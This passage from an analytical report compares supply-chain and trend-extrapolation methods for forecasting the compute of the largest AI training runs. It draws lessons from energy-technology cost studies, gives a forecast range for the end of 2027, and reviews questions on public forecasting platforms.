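| Largest run, end 2024 | Aug 2023 | +0.75 | +0.90 | +0.83 |
| Largest run, May 2025 | Apr 2025 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Largest run, Feb 2026 | Apr 2025 | +0.48 | +0.90 | +0.69 |

Averaging the two forecasts clearly helped only for packaging. TSMC's plan was too low and the recent trend was too high, so their average, 66,000 wafers a month, fell inside the estimated range. For the stock, all three errors are smaller than the uncertainty in the outcome. For the largest training run, both methods forecast too high a value each time, and the average was always worse than the trend alone.

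Three cases are too few to conclude that trends beat supply models for training runs. Two of them use the same supply model, and the ranking depends on outcomes that could easily change. If GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, counts towards the end of 2024, the supply forecast for that date was exactly right and the trend was 0.15 too low. For February 2026, an unreported run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would make the trend forecast right, and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would make Dean's right.

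A second approach caps the trend at what the chip supply allows. In all three run cases the supply figure was above the trend, so the cap changes nothing. The cap is more useful when the trend is far too high. Lohn and Musser's 2022 estimate of chip supply, though itself far too high, was equivalent to about 17 million H100s. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Capping OpenAI's 2018 trend at that level would have cut its error for July 2025 from between +3.0 and +4.7 to +2.0. That is still an error of a factor of 100, because no developer has all the world's chips.

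The third approach keeps the supply model but extrapolates the developer share and run fraction from their own trends instead of assuming them. It can be tested only on the February 2026 case. Dean's 18 million H100e and 9% share give 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the run fraction is 30%, the fraction of its chips that OpenAI seems to have used for GPT-4.5. This matches the trend extrapolation and has a log error of +0.5. If the run fraction is 5%, as the first estimate of GPT-4.5's compute implies, the result is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a log error of −0.3. Even with GPT-5's run fraction of about 4%, there are only two or three data points, too few to fit a trend.

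The developer with the most chips also doesn't always set the record. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours, spread over 90 days, would occupy about 114,000 H100s, more than half of the 200,000 that Dean thought xAI had at the end of 2024. A model of OpenAI's share and run fraction would therefore have missed the record run.

Correcting a known bias may improve a forecast more than averaging does. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* subtracts half of the previous month's error from the combined airline forecasts, which lowers their mean squared error from 150 to 103. The same method would have improved the packaging forecast. By August 2024, the previous year's forecasts for the end of 2024 already looked too low by 0.07 (JPMorgan), 0.18 (the third party) or 0.32 (TrendForce) orders of magnitude. Raising the forecast of 54,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 by half of any of these errors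 gives between 58,000 and 78,000, and each result is closer to the outcome than the original forecast.

The same correction is unreliable for training runs. Subtracting Patel and Nishball's full error of +0.9 for the end of 2024 from Dean's forecast for February 2026 gives exactly Grok 4's training compute. Subtracting it from his forecast for May 2025 gives 1.25 × 10²⁶, which is 0.5 too low.

### Tests on energy technology

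Researchers have compared forecasting methods much more thoroughly for energy costs than for AI training compute. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares the forecasts each method would have given for 2019, starting from various past years, with the actual costs of six technologies. Some forecasts were experts' own estimates. Others came from models that extrapolated cost against time (as in Moore's law) or against cumulative production (Wright's law).

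The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often. Their medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the institutes involved. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The researchers warned against concluding that models do better in general, because they had few technologies to test and progress in these is correlated.

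Both methods underestimated progress in five of the six technologies, and this result is more relevant to compute. Meng and colleagues attribute the underestimates to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets. Averaging can't remove an error that both methods share, and the packaging forecasts of 2023 failed in much the same way when demand for AI changed the industry. The analogy is limited because supply-chain forecasters count factories and orders, while the energy experts relied on judgement.

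*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ran a larger test of extrapolation alone, comparing six proposed laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which relies on cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. Supply-chain forecasters try to predict something close to cumulative production, so knowing how many units an industry will make can improve a trend forecast without replacing it.

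Some later work combines expert judgement with historical data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customising it needs, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. Experts had done badly when asked for the costs directly. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also proposed a hybrid after finding that expert forecasts were often inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

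The equivalent for compute would be to forecast the number of chips from supply-chain knowledge, which has been accurate for that purpose, and to forecast how developers use them from past data. This is the third approach above, and it fails for now because outsiders have so little past data on run fractions.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

If training compute grows 4x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest training run by the end of 2027 would use about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

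For the supply model, assume that the leading developer has 20 million H100e by then, the top of the 15–20 million that Dean projected. Other evidence supports a figure of that size. OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose about 1.5x in 2025, to 8.7%. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about 20% of a stock of roughly 106 million. Separately, the 12 GW that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI might reach by the end of 2027 would power about 21 million H100e if the company's whole fleet did 1.4x more work per watt each year. With a run fraction of 20%, 40% utilisation and 90 days:

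> 20 million × 0.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The two forecasts differ by only 0.11 in log units, so any weighting gives between 1.2 and 1.6 × 10²⁸. But the agreement is not independent confirmation, since the 20% run fraction is a guess. Changing one input at a time shows how little pins it down:

| Input and central value | Low case | Result (FLOP) | High case | Result (FLOP) |
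|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: growth of 4x a year | 3x | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 5x | 2.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Supply: 20 million H100e | 10 million | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 30 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Supply: run fraction of 20% | 4% | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 50% | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Supply: utilisation of 40% | 20% | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 60% | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Supply: 90 days | 60 days | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 210 days | 2.9 × 10²⁸ |

Ten million H100e is roughly what the leader would have if its share stayed near 9%. Thirty million is a little more than OpenAI would have after two more years of 4x growth. The 4% is GPT-5's estimated run fraction. A 90-day run in mid-2025 would become about 210 days if training times kept growing 1.4x a year.

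If each supply row is a 90% range and the inputs vary independently, the supply forecast ranges from about 1.6 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the run fraction accounts for three-fifths of the variance. The trend forecast ranges from about 4 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, allowing for a threefold error in the estimate for Grok 4. If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the Bates and Granger method gives the trend 70% of the weight. The combined forecast is 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range of 3.8 × 10²⁷ to 4.5 × 10²⁸. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom, compared with fourteen times for the trend alone.

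Capping the trend makes more difference at the high end. If the largest data center keeps growing 3.3x a year from 1.5 million H100e in November 2026, it will have about 5.6 million at the end of 2027 and could perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. If it grows 2.2x a year, as the mid-2026 list of planned sites implies, it could perform 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run on the 4x-a-year training compute trend would therefore need roughly all of the world's largest site for 90 days, and one on the 5x trend would need more time or several sites. Developers may well do either, so training runs could exceed the cap.

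Three considerations point to the lower half of the range. If a model released at the end of 2027 trained from July to September, and its developer's compute was growing 3.4x a year, the supply forecast falls to about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The trend was also 0.48 orders of magnitude, or about three times, above the known record in February 2026. The same error at the end of 2027 would put the record at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ the trend predicts. If Josh You is right that no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP will appear before 2027, reaching the trend by that December would take either a sixteenfold jump within the year or very large amounts of post-training.

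Dean's scenario, in which training compute adds up to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2027, is near the top of the range.

### What forecasting platforms have asked

Public forecasting platforms collect predictions from many people, who may use either method or neither. The results so far are few and hard to interpret.

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) was open from January 2021 to March 2025, with separate answers for several dates. For one date, Metaculus gives a median forecast of 16,980 petaflop/s-days and a result of 13,500, a log error of +0.10. The result equals 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the date must fall between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Forecasters on the platform can keep updating their answers, so the median may date from the last few weeks, when the result was much easier to predict. The same error would be excellent for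 a forecast made years ahead.

People did slightly worse on cost. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median forecast for one year was $128 million and the answer was $178 million, a log error of −0.14. Most of the packaging forecasts were also too low.

Questions about thresholds can also fail for reasons unrelated to compute. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. The community put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting rule that day. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 passed the threshold a month later, so the forecasters were right about the compute, but the annulled question was not scored.

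The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasters rather than methods, using 169 participants in the 2022 tournament and the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Most of those questions were not about compute, but the result gives little reason to expect that specialist knowledge alone would have produced better forecasts.

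The next public test closes on 1 June 2027. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will have published a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP by then, with separate answers for American and other developers. Growth of 4x a year from Grok 4 would put the record at about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that date, and growth of 1.44x a year would be enough to reach the threshold.

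A resolution of no would not refute the trend. The RAND Forecasting Initiative will accept developers' statements first and, if there are none, Epoch AI's estimates at any level of confidence. If no developer discloses a figure and Epoch AI can't estimate one, the question would resolve as no even if a run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP had taken place.
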